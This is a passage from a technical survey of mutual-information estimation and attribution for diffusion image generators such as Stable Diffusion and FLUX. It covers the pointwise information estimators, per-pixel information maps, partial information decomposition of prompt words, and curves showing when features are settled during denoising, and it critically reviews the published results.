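which approaches ½ ln 4 as γ grows. That is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit. The standard formula for Gaussian variables, ½ log₂(Var X / Var Z), gives the same answer. About 0.66 bits come from SNRs below 1, and 0.95 from SNRs below 10.

### Two values for one image

For a single image and caption, Kong and colleagues give two versions of pointwise information. Here ε is the noise that was actually added and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it:

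iˢ(x; y) = ½ ∫ E[‖ε − ε̂(x_α)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_α | y)‖²] dα

iᵒ(x; y) = ½ ∫ E[‖ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α | y)‖²] dα.

The first, called the standard definition, is the difference between log-probabilities. It is negative when the caption makes the image harder to denoise. The second depends only on the distance between the two predictions, so it can't be negative. It also varies less from one noise sample to the next because it doesn't include the actual noise.

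With perfect denoisers, the two versions have the same average over all pairs. *MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof using the orthogonality principle, which says that the best denoiser's remaining error is uncorrelated with anything that can be computed from its inputs. The difference between the predictions with and without the prompt is one such quantity, so the cross term disappears when the squared error is expanded. In the Gaussian case at an SNR of 1, the best prediction is 0.8x₁ without the prompt and 0.5x₁ + 0.5y with it. The mean squared distance between these predictions is 0.3, which equals the difference between their mean squared errors, 0.8 and 0.5.

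For an individual pair, however, the two values can differ widely. Suppose y = 2 but x = 0, because the unspecified detail cancelled the prompt's effect. The standard version then gives −1.9 bits and the orthogonal version gives +3.1 bits. If x and y are both 0, the standard version gives 1 bit and the orthogonal version gives 0.2 bits. The orthogonal version is large whenever the prompt changes the prediction a lot, even if the change is away from the real image. So although it is more stable, it is a poor measure of whether a caption is true of a picture.

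### Why imperfect denoisers give neither an upper nor a lower bound

The identity holds for the best possible denoisers, which a trained network only approximates. Suppose the network's error exceeds the minimum by a without the prompt and by b with it. The measured difference is then the true difference plus a − b, so it is too large if a is greater than b, too small if a is less than b, and correct if they are equal. In the Gaussian example, an error of 0.9 instead of 0.8 without the prompt raises the difference from 0.3 to 0.4, while an error of 0.6 instead of 0.5 with the prompt lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2.

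The same problem arises with bounds on log-probabilities. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) derives a training objective for diffusion models that is an upper bound on the negative log-probability. The bound is never below the true value, but the difference between two such bounds can be above or below the true difference. The same is true of the bound used to train VAEs.

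The orthogonal version can also give an estimate that is too low or too high. If both networks smooth out fine differences, their predictions are too close together and the estimate is too low. If two separately trained networks make unrelated mistakes, the distance between their predictions is positive even when the prompt is irrelevant. Averaging over more images does not bring this estimate to zero, because squared distances can't be negative.

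Small errors matter most at low noise, where the integral covers a wide range of SNRs. In the Gaussian case, SNRs from 10 to 100 contribute less than 0.05 bits, but if the denoiser's error without the prompt were 0.01 too high throughout this range, the estimate would rise by about 0.65 bits. Pan and colleagues found that networks tend to be inaccurate at low noise, and that adding up the raw differences can overestimate the information or fail to converge. They fit a smooth curve over the reliable range and use it to extrapolate. Kong and colleagues, by contrast, found that very high and very low SNRs contributed almost nothing in their experiments with Stable Diffusion, so they cut off both ends. Plotting the difference against the noise level can help in choosing between these approaches.

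### MINDE and MMG

The methods so far use an already trained model, but researchers can also train new denoisers on pairs of samples purely to estimate mutual information. This also works for GANs and other models that don't provide probabilities. *MINDE* (Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi, 2023) does this with score functions. A score function is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data with respect to that data. This gradient points towards more probable data and does not attribute an output to its inputs. The conditional version of MINDE adds up the squared distance between the scores with and without the second variable. Since a score is a linear function of the denoised image, this version agrees with the orthogonal formula when the networks are perfect. A second version trains a diffusion model on both variables jointly.

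Franzese and colleagues show that the error of their estimator, MINDE, depends on the difference between the errors of the two scores, so two inaccurate networks can still give an accurate result if they make the same errors. They also see an advantage in not having a bound. Many older neural estimators maximise a lower bound on mutual information, and McAllester and Stratos proved that the number of samples needed for a guaranteed bound can grow exponentially with the information being measured. MINDE avoids this restriction, but its estimate can exceed the true value.

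MMG, the estimator of Yu and colleagues, uses denoising errors instead of scores. It trains a preliminary network to find the noise levels at which denoising becomes effective, then concentrates its sampling there. The team tested it on 40 artificial problems with known answers, including skewed, spiral-shaped and heavy-tailed distributions. The best version, which uses the orthogonal formula, succeeded on 39, compared with 35 for MINDE. Direct subtraction was much less stable on some problems. On one heavy-tailed distribution with a true value of 0.45, it averaged 0.77, with a standard deviation of 1.06 between runs.

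When the true information was high, between 10 and 15, direct subtraction became more accurate than the orthogonal formula. The orthogonal formula consistently gave values that were too low because the trained denoisers were smoother than the ideal ones. In one case with a true value of 9.90, an estimate with adapted sampling reached only 8.08. The better formula thus depends on roughly how much information there is, which the user does not yet know. It is sensible to compute both, since a large disagreement means that at least one is wrong.

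These problems had at most 100 dimensions, and each had its own small network. The correct values are not known for real prompts and photographs. On handwritten digits, Yu and colleagues could check only for consistency, for example whether the information between an image and its top rows rises as more rows are included. MMG passed these tests, as MINDE had. A high score on the artificial problems supports the mathematics and the implementation, but it doesn't show that an estimate from Stable Diffusion is accurate.

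### Testing word order with Stable Diffusion

In 2023, Kong and colleagues used pointwise information to test whether Stable Diffusion 2.1 could match captions to images. The test set, ARO, pairs each image with its real caption and with versions of that caption that have the parts reordered. In its VG-Relation part, the choice is between two captions, such as "a boy sitting on a chair" and "a chair sitting on a boy", so guessing would be right half the time. The comparison model was OpenCLIP, which is trained to match images with text and has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2.1. DiffITM is an earlier method that chooses the caption with the lowest denoising error.

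| Method | VG-Attribution | VG-Relation | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with pointwise information | 72.0% | 69.1% | 40.1% | 49.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 64.6% | 51.4% | 32.8% | 40.5% |
| DiffITM | 62.9% | 50.0% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated how well diffusion models understand the way words combine, but this explanation of their result is less certain than they suggest. For a given image, the denoising error without a caption is the same whichever caption is being tested. The standard version of pointwise information therefore ranks captions exactly as the denoising error does, provided both weight noise levels the same way. The improvement over DiffITM must therefore come from either the orthogonal version, which Kong and colleagues used as their score, or a different treatment of noise levels.

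The orthogonal version measures how strongly a caption changes the prediction. If sensible sentences change it more than absurd ones, the method could reject "a chair sitting on a boy" without checking the picture. The results for individual relations are compatible with this. Accuracy was 78.9% for "sitting on" and 84.1% for "wearing", compared with 49.7% and 44.9% for OpenCLIP. For "beneath", where both orders often make sense, it was 50.0%, compared with 90.0% for OpenCLIP. Kong and colleagues note that most of the gains came from verbs linking clearly different kinds of objects, and call these "low-hanging fruits". They also report smaller improvements than other researchers achieved by training image–text models on reordered captions.

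Later work supports a more limited conclusion. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) tested diffusion models on a wider range of such tasks and found that they did well on some, such as the position of objects, but not on counting. It also introduced a benchmark of images generated by the models, which showed that results depend heavily on how closely the test images resemble those a model produces, and that a model that can generate a scene cannot always recognise it. A low score on photographs may therefore be partly due to the images being unfamiliar to the model.

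### Selecting images for fine-tuning

Pointwise information can also be used to select the images that best follow a prompt. Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, generated 50 images for each of 700 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and ranked them using a formula based on MINDE. To check the ranking, they compared the order of the first, 25th and last image for each prompt with the order given by two established scores. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.68 with a score trained on human preferences and 0.4 with BLIP-VQA, which uses a separate model to answer questions about the image. The three images were far apart in the ranking, so the test gives little evidence about finer distinctions.

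They also showed people the top image according to each method, and participants could approve more than one. Participants approved the information measure's choice in 69.1% of cases, BLIP-VQA's in 73.5%, and the preference score's in 52.2%. The information measure came close to the best alternative without needing another model or any human ratings.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the top image for each prompt. Its average alignment score rose from 45.8 to 53.6, and the share of its images that people judged to match the prompt rose from 36% to 48%. Quality and variety declined somewhat, with FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images differs from real ones, worsening from 17.1 to an average of 18.7. For spatial relations, training on the model's own images barely raised the score, from 15.8 to 15.9, and the researchers had to use images from another model that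 was better at such prompts. Selection can reinforce what a model sometimes gets right, but it helps little when none of the 50 images is correct.

Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use rectified flow, in which the network predicts the velocity that carries noise towards an image along a nearly straight path. *RFMI* (Wang, Franzese and colleagues, 2025) derives a corresponding formula for mutual information from these velocities and applies it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The estimate is again neither an upper nor a lower bound. Wang and colleagues selected better training images when they replaced the ordinary prediction with a "guided" one, which exaggerates the prompt's effect and which image generators commonly use to follow prompts more closely. The resulting numbers are useful for ranking images but no longer measure bits, because the formula requires the ordinary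 prediction.

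## Finding which words inform which parts of an image

The measurements so far give one number for a whole picture. Since a squared error is a sum over pixels, the same runs of the denoiser also give a number for each pixel, and these form a heat map in bits. Kong and colleagues drew such maps for the words in captions and compared them with attention maps, object outlines, and the changes in the picture after someone deletes the word.

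### One term per pixel

For pixel j, the standard and orthogonal versions of pointwise information are

iˢⱼ(x; y) = ½ ∫ E[(ε − ε̂(x_α))ⱼ² − (ε − ε̂(x_α | y))ⱼ²] dα

iᵒⱼ(x; y) = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α | y))ⱼ²] dα.

Summing either version over all pixels gives the total for the whole image. Kong and colleagues map the orthogonal version, which cannot be negative, and sum it over the channels of each pixel. In Stable Diffusion, a "pixel" is one position in the compressed image, which is a 64 by 64 grid for a 512 by 512 picture. The brightest colour on their maps stands for 0.15 bits per pixel. The total printed next to each map comes from the standard version, which can be negative, so a map with bright patches can have a negative total.

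The denoiser receives the whole noisy image, so the value at a pixel measures how much the word improves the estimate of that pixel when all the others are already partly visible. This differs from the mutual information between the word and that pixel alone. In the earlier Gaussian example, the prompt provides 1 bit about a single number. If the image consists of two identical copies of that number, each pixel alone shares 1 bit with the prompt, and so does the pair, so each pixel receives half a bit. A large uniform area such as a blue sky may look faint for this reason. Conversely, if a word determines only whether two pixels match, as in the XOR case, each pixel receives half a bit even though neither alone shares any information with the word.

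The user can map a word on its own by comparing a run on that word alone with a run on an empty prompt. They can also map the word's conditional information given the rest of the prompt. For nouns, Kong and colleagues found that the conditional map usually shows the object more clearly and suppresses the background. One of their exceptions is a photograph whose caption contains both "turboprop" and "airplane". The map for "airplane" alone highlights the aircraft, but the conditional map does not, because "turboprop" already identifies it. So a blank conditional map doesn't mean that the model failed to connect the word with the object.

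The two measurements differ most for abstract words. Over 100 photographs with object nouns, the totals per image with and without the rest of the caption had a correlation of 0.89. For a smaller set of verbs, adjectives, prepositions and similar words, the correlation was 0.17, and most of the conditional values were close to zero, apparently because the rest of the caption makes such words easy to guess. Mapping an adjective alone is a better way to see what it refers to. Kong and colleagues judged those maps more plausible than attention maps, but they judged by eye because nobody can say exactly which pixels correspond to an abstract word.

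### Comparison with attention maps

DAAM (Tang et al., 2022) is a common way to draw attention maps for Stable Diffusion. It combines a word's attention weights across layers and denoising steps.

Kong and colleagues tested both kinds of map on object segmentation, the task of marking the pixels that belong to an object. They selected 6,927 combinations of photograph, caption and object from COCO in which the caption names the object, covering 79 categories. They rescaled each map to between 0 and 1, marked every pixel above a threshold, and compared the marked region with the one human annotators had outlined. The score, mIoU, is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, averaged over all cases.

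| Method | 1 step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Attention | 37.9% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| Conditional information | 21.7% | 32.3% | 33.2% | 33.6% |
| Attention and information combined | 38.0% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 42.8% |

Attention outperformed conditional information at every setting. The researchers used whichever threshold gave the best score, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The poor result for conditional information at one step is unsurprising, because a single noise level approximates an integral badly.

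For the combined method, Kong and colleagues read the attention weights while the denoiser processed the noise levels chosen for the information estimate, rather than adding the two heat maps as the name might suggest. At each of those levels, the denoiser receives the real photograph with fresh noise, whereas ordinary DAAM follows one continuous sequence of steps. The gain of 8 points therefore suggests that these are better conditions for reading attention, but it doesn't show that the bits supply anything that attention lacks.

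Segmentation is also a doubtful test of an information map. Kong and colleagues point out that some parts of an object are more informative than others. Their maps for "elephant" concentrate on the eyes, ears and tusks, and a map that leaves out the animal's flank scores lower even if the flank is uninformative. Pixels outside the object can also be informative, such as the vapour trail behind an aircraft. The scores do show that attention is the better choice for cutting out objects.

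### What happens when someone deletes the word

A more relevant test is whether either map predicts the effect of an intervention. Kong and colleagues treated Stable Diffusion as a deterministic process that can run in both directions. They ran it backwards from a real photograph and its caption to find the noise that would produce that photograph. Running it forwards from that noise with the same caption almost always recovered the original closely. They then ran it forwards with one word removed from the caption and measured how much the new picture differed from the original.

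In one example, the caption places a woman in a hospital bed. The attention map for "bed" highlights the bed, but deleting the word doesn't change the image, since the rest of the caption already implies a bed. The conditional information of "bed" is correctly low. Over the 100 photographs, the correlations between each score and the size of the change in the image were as follows:

| Level of comparison | Conditional information | Attention |
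|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 0.34 ± 0.010 | 0.24 ± 0.011 |
| Pixels within an image, averaged over images | 0.27 ± 0.002 | 0.21 ± 0.002 |

Kong and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they call conditional information a much better predictor than attention at the level of whole images. Its correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in how much the pictures changed, compared with 6% for attention. With only 100 photographs, the choice of photographs alone could easily shift a correlation by 0.09, so the published error margins of about 0.01 must leave out this source of uncertainty.

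Deleting words with little conditional information generally had little effect on the picture, but deleting words with a lot of it did not always change the picture where the map was bright. The first result is expected because if a word adds no information, an optimal denoiser makes the same prediction with and without it at every noise level. The process then takes the same steps and produces the same picture.

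Where the predictions differ, the first step produces a slightly different intermediate image. The next step starts from that image, so the differences can grow and spread until the whole composition has changed. The information map can't capture this because it compares predictions only on noisy versions of the original photograph, not on the images along the new path. In one case where a single word changed the whole picture, the correlation across pixels was 0.25 for information and −0.21 for attention. In another, where the change stayed local, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.77.

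Words with low conditional information are therefore reasonable candidates for a user to delete without changing the image much. As with the duplicate bits, this holds only for one deletion at a time. If a word has high conditional information, the user has to generate the image again without it to see where the image changes.

### The map in bits is also a squared gradient

With optimal denoisers, the map in bits turns out to be a gradient map of an unusual kind. Pan and colleagues prove this for the average over whole images, and their steps also work for one pixel of one image. Let x_γ = √γ · x + n be the noisy image, as before, and write ∂ⱼ for the derivative with respect to pixel j of that noisy image. Tweedie's formula, a standard result about Gaussian noise, links the best denoiser x̂ to the slope of the log-probability:

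∂ⱼ log p(x_γ) = √γ · x̂ⱼ(x_γ) − x_γ,ⱼ.

The same formula holds when the word y is known. Subtracting one from the other removes the last term:

√γ · [x̂ⱼ(x_γ | y) − x̂ⱼ(x_γ)] = ∂ⱼ [log p(x_γ | y) − log p(x_γ)].

By Bayes' rule, the bracket on the right equals log p(y | x_γ) − log p(y). The second term does not depend on the image, so its derivative is zero. The left-hand side is exactly the difference between the two noise predictions, ε̂ⱼ(x_α) − ε̂ⱼ(x_α | y). Squaring both sides, averaging over the noise and integrating gives

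iᵒⱼ(x; y) = ½ ∫ E[(∂ⱼ log p(y | x_γ))²] dα.

For conditional information, the rest of the prompt, c, is also known, so p(y | x_γ) becomes p(y | x_γ, c). The Gaussian example confirms the result, since at an SNR of 1 the two predictions of the clean image differ by 0.5y − 0.3x₁, and differentiating log p(y | x₁) also gives 0.5y − 0.3x₁.

The map in bits and ordinary gradient-based attribution both use derivatives, but they differentiate different functions with respect to different variables, so neither derivative can replace the other. Attribution for a generator usually differentiates a score of the output with respect to the prompt, which measures how the output would respond to a different prompt. The map in bits differentiates the log-probability of the word with respect to the noisy picture. This measures how much a change at each pixel would alter the evidence for the word, as if the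 diffusion model were a classifier that recognises words in pictures.

Squaring removes the sign, so a bright pixel may count for or against the word. Averaging over noise levels does help with saturation, because the probability of "dog" levels off near 1 for a sharp photograph of a dog but not for the noisier, ambiguous versions that the integral also includes. Kong and colleagues say computer vision researchers seldom use gradient-based attribution because changes that follow a classifier's gradient often mean nothing to a human observer. Their own map is built from squared gradients but looks sensible, perhaps because of the averaging over noise.

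The identity also explains why the map shares a weakness of plain gradients: it depends on units. If we record the first of the two identical pixels in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger. The total is still 1 bit, but the squared differences at the first pixel are now 100 times those at the second, so the first receives 0.99 bits and the second 0.01. Ordinary photographs use one scale for all pixels, but the channels of the compressed images that Stable Diffusion works with have no natural scale, so part of the pattern in its map may come from the autoencoder.

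The identity is only approximate for trained networks, and the difference between two imperfect predictions may not be the gradient of any probability. Pan and colleagues note that one could instead train a single network to predict the gradient of log p(y | x_γ). This avoids comparing two denoisers, but recovering the information then requires dividing by γ, which magnifies errors when the noise is strong.

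### Dividing information between two words

A map for one word can't show whether "turboprop" and "airplane" provide the same information or whether "baseball" changes the meaning of "bat". Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts. Redundant information R is available from either source, unique information U₁ or U₂ from only one of them, and synergistic information S only from both together. The parts must satisfy

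I(Y₁, Y₂; X) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(Y₁; X) = R + U₁

I(Y₂; X) = R + U₂.

These three equations have four unknowns, so one of the parts needs a separate definition. In some cases the choice of definition hardly matters. If both sources and the target are copies of the same fair bit, the only solution without negative parts is 1 bit of redundancy and nothing else. For XOR, it is 1 bit of synergy.

Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, apply the idea to pairs of words in a prompt. They use a definition of redundancy by Finn and Lizier, which works on one pair of words and one picture at a time:

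r = min[−log p(y₁), −log p(y₂)] − min[−log p(y₁ | x), −log p(y₂ | x)].

The first minimum is the surprise of the less surprising word before anyone sees the picture, and the second is the smallest surprise that remains afterwards. The remaining parts follow by subtraction:

u₁ = i(y₁; x) − r

u₂ = i(y₂; x) − r

s = i(y₁, y₂; x) − r − u₁ − u₂.

The denoiser is used to compute the information terms, either for the whole image or for each pixel. The probability of a word, p(y), comes from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Adding the information to log p(y) gives log p(y | x). A conditional version computes the same quantities given the rest of the prompt.

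### Why there is no agreed measure of redundancy

A simple example is a generator whose prompts name a colour, red or blue, and a shape, cube or sphere, with all four combinations equally likely. If the picture always shows exactly the colour and shape requested, each word alone provides 1 bit of information about the picture. The two words are independent, so together they provide 2 bits.

By the formula in *DiffusionPID*, "red" and "cube" are completely redundant. Each word has 1 bit of surprise before the picture appears and none afterwards, so r = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The unique parts are then zero and the synergy is 1 bit. Most people would say instead that each word provides one unique bit, with no redundancy.

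The three equations don't determine the redundancy R, because any value between 0 and 1 satisfies them as long as each unique part is 1 − R and the synergy is R. The choice depends on what redundancy ought to mean. If two sources are redundant only when they provide the same content, R must be 0, because the colour gives no information about the shape. If they only need to remove the same amount of surprise about the same picture, R is 1. Zawar and colleagues state that redundancy should capture the same information and not merely the same amount, but their formula doesn't achieve this here. Kong and colleagues give the lack of a canonical decomposition as one reason this approach to explaining models has remained mostly unexplored. Anyone who reports redundancy in bits should therefore name the definition. A high value doesn't always mean that a word is dispensable, since without "red" this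 generator would have to guess the colour.

The formula can also give a positive redundancy for a single pixel when only one of the two words has anything to do with it. Suppose that one word has a surprise of 10 bits and the other 12, and that the first provides 0.1 bits about the pixel while the second provides none. The redundancy is then 10 − min(9.9, 12), or 0.1 bits, and the second word's uniqueness is −0.1 bits. Words commonly differ in surprise by whole bits, while a pixel carries a fraction of a bit. So if the software follows the published formulas exactly, the redundancy map for two words will often just repeat the map of the more common one.

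### What DiffusionPID found

Zawar and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using prompts written mostly by language models or assembled from lists of related objects. Their 242 homonym prompts place each ambiguous word in two contexts. In a prompt about a man swinging a baseball bat, "bat" had higher synergy with "baseball" than with words such as "He". The synergy map for "bowl" highlighted the relevant object both when the word was paired with "ceramic" and when it was paired with "game". When a prompt used "mole" for a spy among coworkers, the model still generated the animal, and the synergy between "mole" and "coworker" was low. They conclude that the model had not learned to combine the two words.

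Zawar and colleagues expected synonyms to have high redundancy, and the redundancy map for "bed" and "mattress" did highlight the bed. They then tested pairs of similar but distinct objects, 197 from COCO's categories and 798 from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Given such a pair, the model sometimes draws only one of the objects or fuses them. The prompt "A cat and an elephant" produced a blend of the two animals, with high redundancy in the fused region. They say the model confuses the meanings of the two words. But it is equally plausible that the redundancy results from the fusion, because both words describe a blended animal about equally well, whatever caused the blend.

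They also deleted words that scored as redundant. Removing "mouse" changed one picture very little, while removing "laptop" changed it a great deal. The attention map and the maps of ordinary and conditional information were all bright for "mouse", which would have suggested a larger effect. This is consistent with the experiment by Kong and colleagues, in which high conditional information did not reliably predict the effect of a deletion.

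The evidence for all of this is mainly example pictures. Zawar and colleagues don't report how often high synergy coincided with the correct meaning, or how often a redundant word was unnecessary. Their comparison with other methods on similar words is also uneven. For attention and ordinary information, they kept only pixels more than 1.5 standard deviations above a map's average, then took the overlap of the two words' maps. They criticise the results for being sparse, but a threshold that discards most of each map would make almost any overlap sparse.

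They studied gender more systematically. They combined 188 occupations with "male" and "female", generated a picture for each prompt, and rescaled the redundancy between gender and occupation to run from 0 to 1. For "doctor", the redundancy was 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female". For "babysitter", it was 0.240 with "male" and 0.531 with "female". The averages over all occupations were 0.286 for "male" and 0.194 for "female", which they interpret as a bias against generating women. The pattern fits familiar stereotypes, but every prompt stated the gender, so the experiment did not measure how often the model draws men or women when the prompt gives only the occupation. The scores may also reflect the probability BERT assigns to each word. Generating many pictures from the word "doctor" alone and counting the men and women would test for bias more directly.

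### Where the text encoder puts a word's meaning

All these methods treat each word as a separate input, but the denoiser receives vectors from a text encoder. The encoder produces one vector for each token in the prompt and may mix information between them. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) studied this mixing in *Follow the Flow*. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors of selected tokens, and replaced all the others with vectors from an empty prompt. They then generated a picture and asked a vision-language model whether a given object or attribute appeared in it.

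They applied this to 3,891 items, such as "pelican" or "Sydney Opera House", in 1,053 prompts. Their main results come from the image generator FLUX-schnell. In 89% of cases, at least one token could produce the item alone, and usually only one or two could. For "pelican", which is split into "pe", "lic" and "an", the vector for "lic" produced the bird and the other two did not. Among items with several tokens, 52% of the tokens could not produce the item alone.

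Removing those tokens rarely did harm. Across 339 prompts, the share of pictures that failed to match the prompt fell from 16.5% to 13%, a net improvement on about 12 prompts. Kaplan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise dispensable tokens from their vectors, so that a user doesn't need to generate a picture for each one. The classifier was right 83% of the time.

Meaning can also move between items. Among 15,950 pairs, about 11% of the pictures generated from one item's vectors contained the other item, which did not appear when the first item was encoded alone. This figure is approximate because the vision-language model agreed with human annotators in 81% of the cases checked for this part of the study. Some of the movement is harmful. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produces a pool table, and a zebra standing near a bus station becomes a zebra crossing.

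To find where such errors begin, Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts that the model misinterprets even though the context makes the intended meaning clear. In 93% of cases, the wrong meaning was already present in the item's own vectors before the denoiser ran. Replacing those vectors with ones encoded from a short phrase alone, such as "standing zebra", reduced the share of wrong interpretations from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in a related model, FLUX-dev. Another method, which confines each object to its own region, reduced it to 43% and 39%, respectively.

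For heat maps, it therefore matters whether a word is removed before or after encoding. Kong and colleagues delete it from the text and encode the prompt again, so their conditional information includes the word's influence on the vectors of its neighbours. An attention map shows only where the denoiser uses one token's vector, whatever meaning that vector holds. The map for "pool" could highlight a billiard table, and the map for "pe" may give little information about the pelican. The 89% figure doesn't apply to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP text encoder. In another model with CLIP encoding, Kaplan and colleagues found that a single summary token holds most of the meaning, and a map of attention to one word omits that token.

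## Finding when during generation a feature is settled

A heat map in bits adds up contributions from every noise level, so it shows where a word matters but not when. Plotting each noise level's contribution separately gives a curve that shows at which stage of denoising a feature contributes its information. Pan and colleagues build such curves from denoising errors with and without the feature. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) tracks how uncertain the class of a picture remains at each stage.

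### From a total to a curve

By the I-MMSE identity, a noisy image gains information about a feature Y, as the SNR γ rises, at the rate

D(γ) = ½ [mmse(γ) − mmse(γ | Y)],

which Pan and colleagues call the feature information density. Since the SNR covers many powers of ten during generation, they plot the density against ln γ and multiply it by γ, so that the area under the curve still equals the mutual information between the image and Y.

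In the earlier Gaussian example, where the prompt provides 1 bit, the density on the logarithmic axis is 1.5γ / ((1 + 4γ)(1 + γ)) nats, which peaks at γ = ½. On the plain γ axis, the density is highest at γ = 0 and falls from there. The point where a feature seems to enter therefore depends partly on the choice of axis, but the accumulated information is the same on both, with half of the bit arriving by γ = ½.

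The density also describes noisy versions of real images. Using it to find when a feature is settled during generation assumes that the model's partly generated images look like real images with noise added. This is true for a perfect denoiser but only roughly true for a trained one.

### Chaining features that overlap

Features of a picture share information. The outline of an elephant, for example, already gives away the class "elephant". Separate curves for class and outline would count the shared part twice, so Pan and colleagues add the features one at a time. They train one denoiser with no extra input, one with the class, one with the class and a mask marking the object's area, and one that also receives the edges inside that area. Each curve compares neighbours in this chain. For the mask it is

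½γ [mmse(γ | class) − mmse(γ | class, mask)],

which is the rate at which the noisy image gains information about the mask beyond what the class already gives. The areas under the three curves add up to the information in all three features together. Anything that two features share goes to whichever comes first in the chain.

The first test was on frequency bands. Low bands hold the broad areas of light and dark in a picture, high bands hold the fine texture, and most researchers already expected diffusion models to settle the low bands first. The test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used 17 bands. Measuring each band separately gave curves that overlapped heavily, but chaining the bands from coarse to fine produced a clear progression, with each finer band peaking at a higher SNR. Twelve bands of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, showed the same order.

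These tests also showed two ways the calculation can fail. First, a band computed exactly from a continuous image can carry infinite information, because it fixes some of the image's values with unlimited precision. Pan and colleagues therefore add a little noise to each band. Within the range of SNRs they sampled, this changed the total on CIFAR-10 by 0.32%. But when they extrapolated beyond that range without the added noise, the fitted curve for one high band peaked at an SNR of 10¹², although the data ended at about 29. The second failure came from fitting smooth curves to the two denoising errors separately and then subtracting. The errors are large and nearly equal, and the result was around −100,000 nats, although mutual information cannot be negative. Fitting the difference directly avoided this.

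### Four ways of representing an image

Pan and colleagues then applied the chain of class, mask and edges to diffusion models that work on four different image representations. They used photographs from 485 ImageNet classes for which an automatic tool could reliably mark the object. To compare training speed, they separately trained an unconditional network of the same design on each representation for 200 passes through the data and recorded the best FID (lower is better).

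| Representation | What the denoiser works on | Order in which features peak | Best FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Colour values | Mask before class | 78.51 |
| SDVAE | Compressed image, as in Stable Diffusion | Not class, mask, edges | 30.83 |
| VAVAE | Compressed image aligned with a vision model's features | Class first; mask and edges overlap | 21.16 |
| RAE | Features from the vision model DINOv2 | Class, mask, edges | 8.39 |

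In pixel space, the mask contributed earlier and more strongly than the class, even though the class came first in the chain and was therefore credited with all the information they share. This contradicts the common description of diffusion as settling what a picture shows before its layout. Only RAE gave the full order of class, mask, then edges, with peaks at ln γ = −3.75, −2.75 and −1.75, or SNRs of about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.17. These positions can be compared with one another but not with those in another representation, because the SNR depends on the scale of the representation's values.

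To check whether the order of the chain had produced this result, they put the mask before the class. The RAE peaks moved to −4.00 for the class and −3.25 for the mask, so the class still came first, but by a smaller margin. The peak for edges stayed at −1.75. The edge curve is conditional on both class and mask in either case, so this is reassuring about the measurement but adds no evidence about the order in which the features are settled. They did not report the same check for pixels.

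A less well-trained denoiser can shift the curves more than this. After 20 passes through the data, a small RAE network's class peak was at −5.00. By 60 passes, its three peaks matched those of a network more than six times its size. How much adding the edges lowered RAE's validation loss also depended on how the network received the conditions, with a drop of about 0.00001 in one design and about 0.003 in another. Pan and colleagues also found that networks trained from scratch can lead to different conclusions from networks that start from a pretrained model. Each curve comes from a single training run because repeating the runs would have taken too much compute.

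The representations with cleaner orders also trained faster, but this is a correlation over only four cases. Unlike pixels, RAE starts from the output of a vision model that has already learned to recognise objects, which could plausibly produce both the clean order and the fast training. Showing that the order itself matters would require changing it while holding the rest fixed. Pan and colleagues make no causal claim and suggest using the curves as one signal when choosing a representation.

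### How uncertain the class remains

Handke and colleagues measure the class-conditional entropy H(Z | X_t), the uncertainty about the class Z that remains when only the noisy image X_t is known. Noise increases with t, so the entropy rises with t, and generation runs from large t down to 0. Since H(Z | X_t) = H(Z) − I(Z; X_t), the noisy image gains information about the class quickly during generation where the entropy curve is steep. Physicists who study diffusion call the transition from an undecided class to a decided one "speciation".

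The slope of the curve is

dH(Z | X_t)/dt = (g_t² / 4) Σᵣ Σₛ p(r) E[p(s | X_t) · ‖Sᵣ(X_t) − Sₛ(X_t)‖² | Z = r],

where g_t sets how fast the process adds noise and Sᵣ is the score function of class r, the gradient of its log-density at X_t. Each term concerns a picture of class r and a rival class s. It multiplies the probability that the noisy picture belongs to the rival by the squared difference between the directions in which the two classes would pull it. The entropy changes quickly only if the rival is still plausible and the two directions still differ.

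An artificial case with known answers shows how narrow that stretch is. Take two equally likely classes of images with d = 10,000 values each. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 per value, and the squared distance between the two centres is also 10,000. The noising process shrinks the data by a factor of e⁻ᵗ and adds enough noise to keep the variance at 1. The outcome then depends on one control parameter, the squared distance between the shrunken centres divided by the variance:

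λ(t) = d · e⁻²ᵗ.

For an image from one of the classes, the log-odds in favour of that class are Gaussian with mean λ/2 and variance λ. This distribution determines the error rate and the remaining entropy.

| Time t | Control parameter λ | Wrong guesses by the best possible classifier | Entropy left about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 45% | 0.99 bits |
| 4.6 | 1 | 31% | 0.84 bits |
| 3 | 25 | 0.6% | 0.03 bits |

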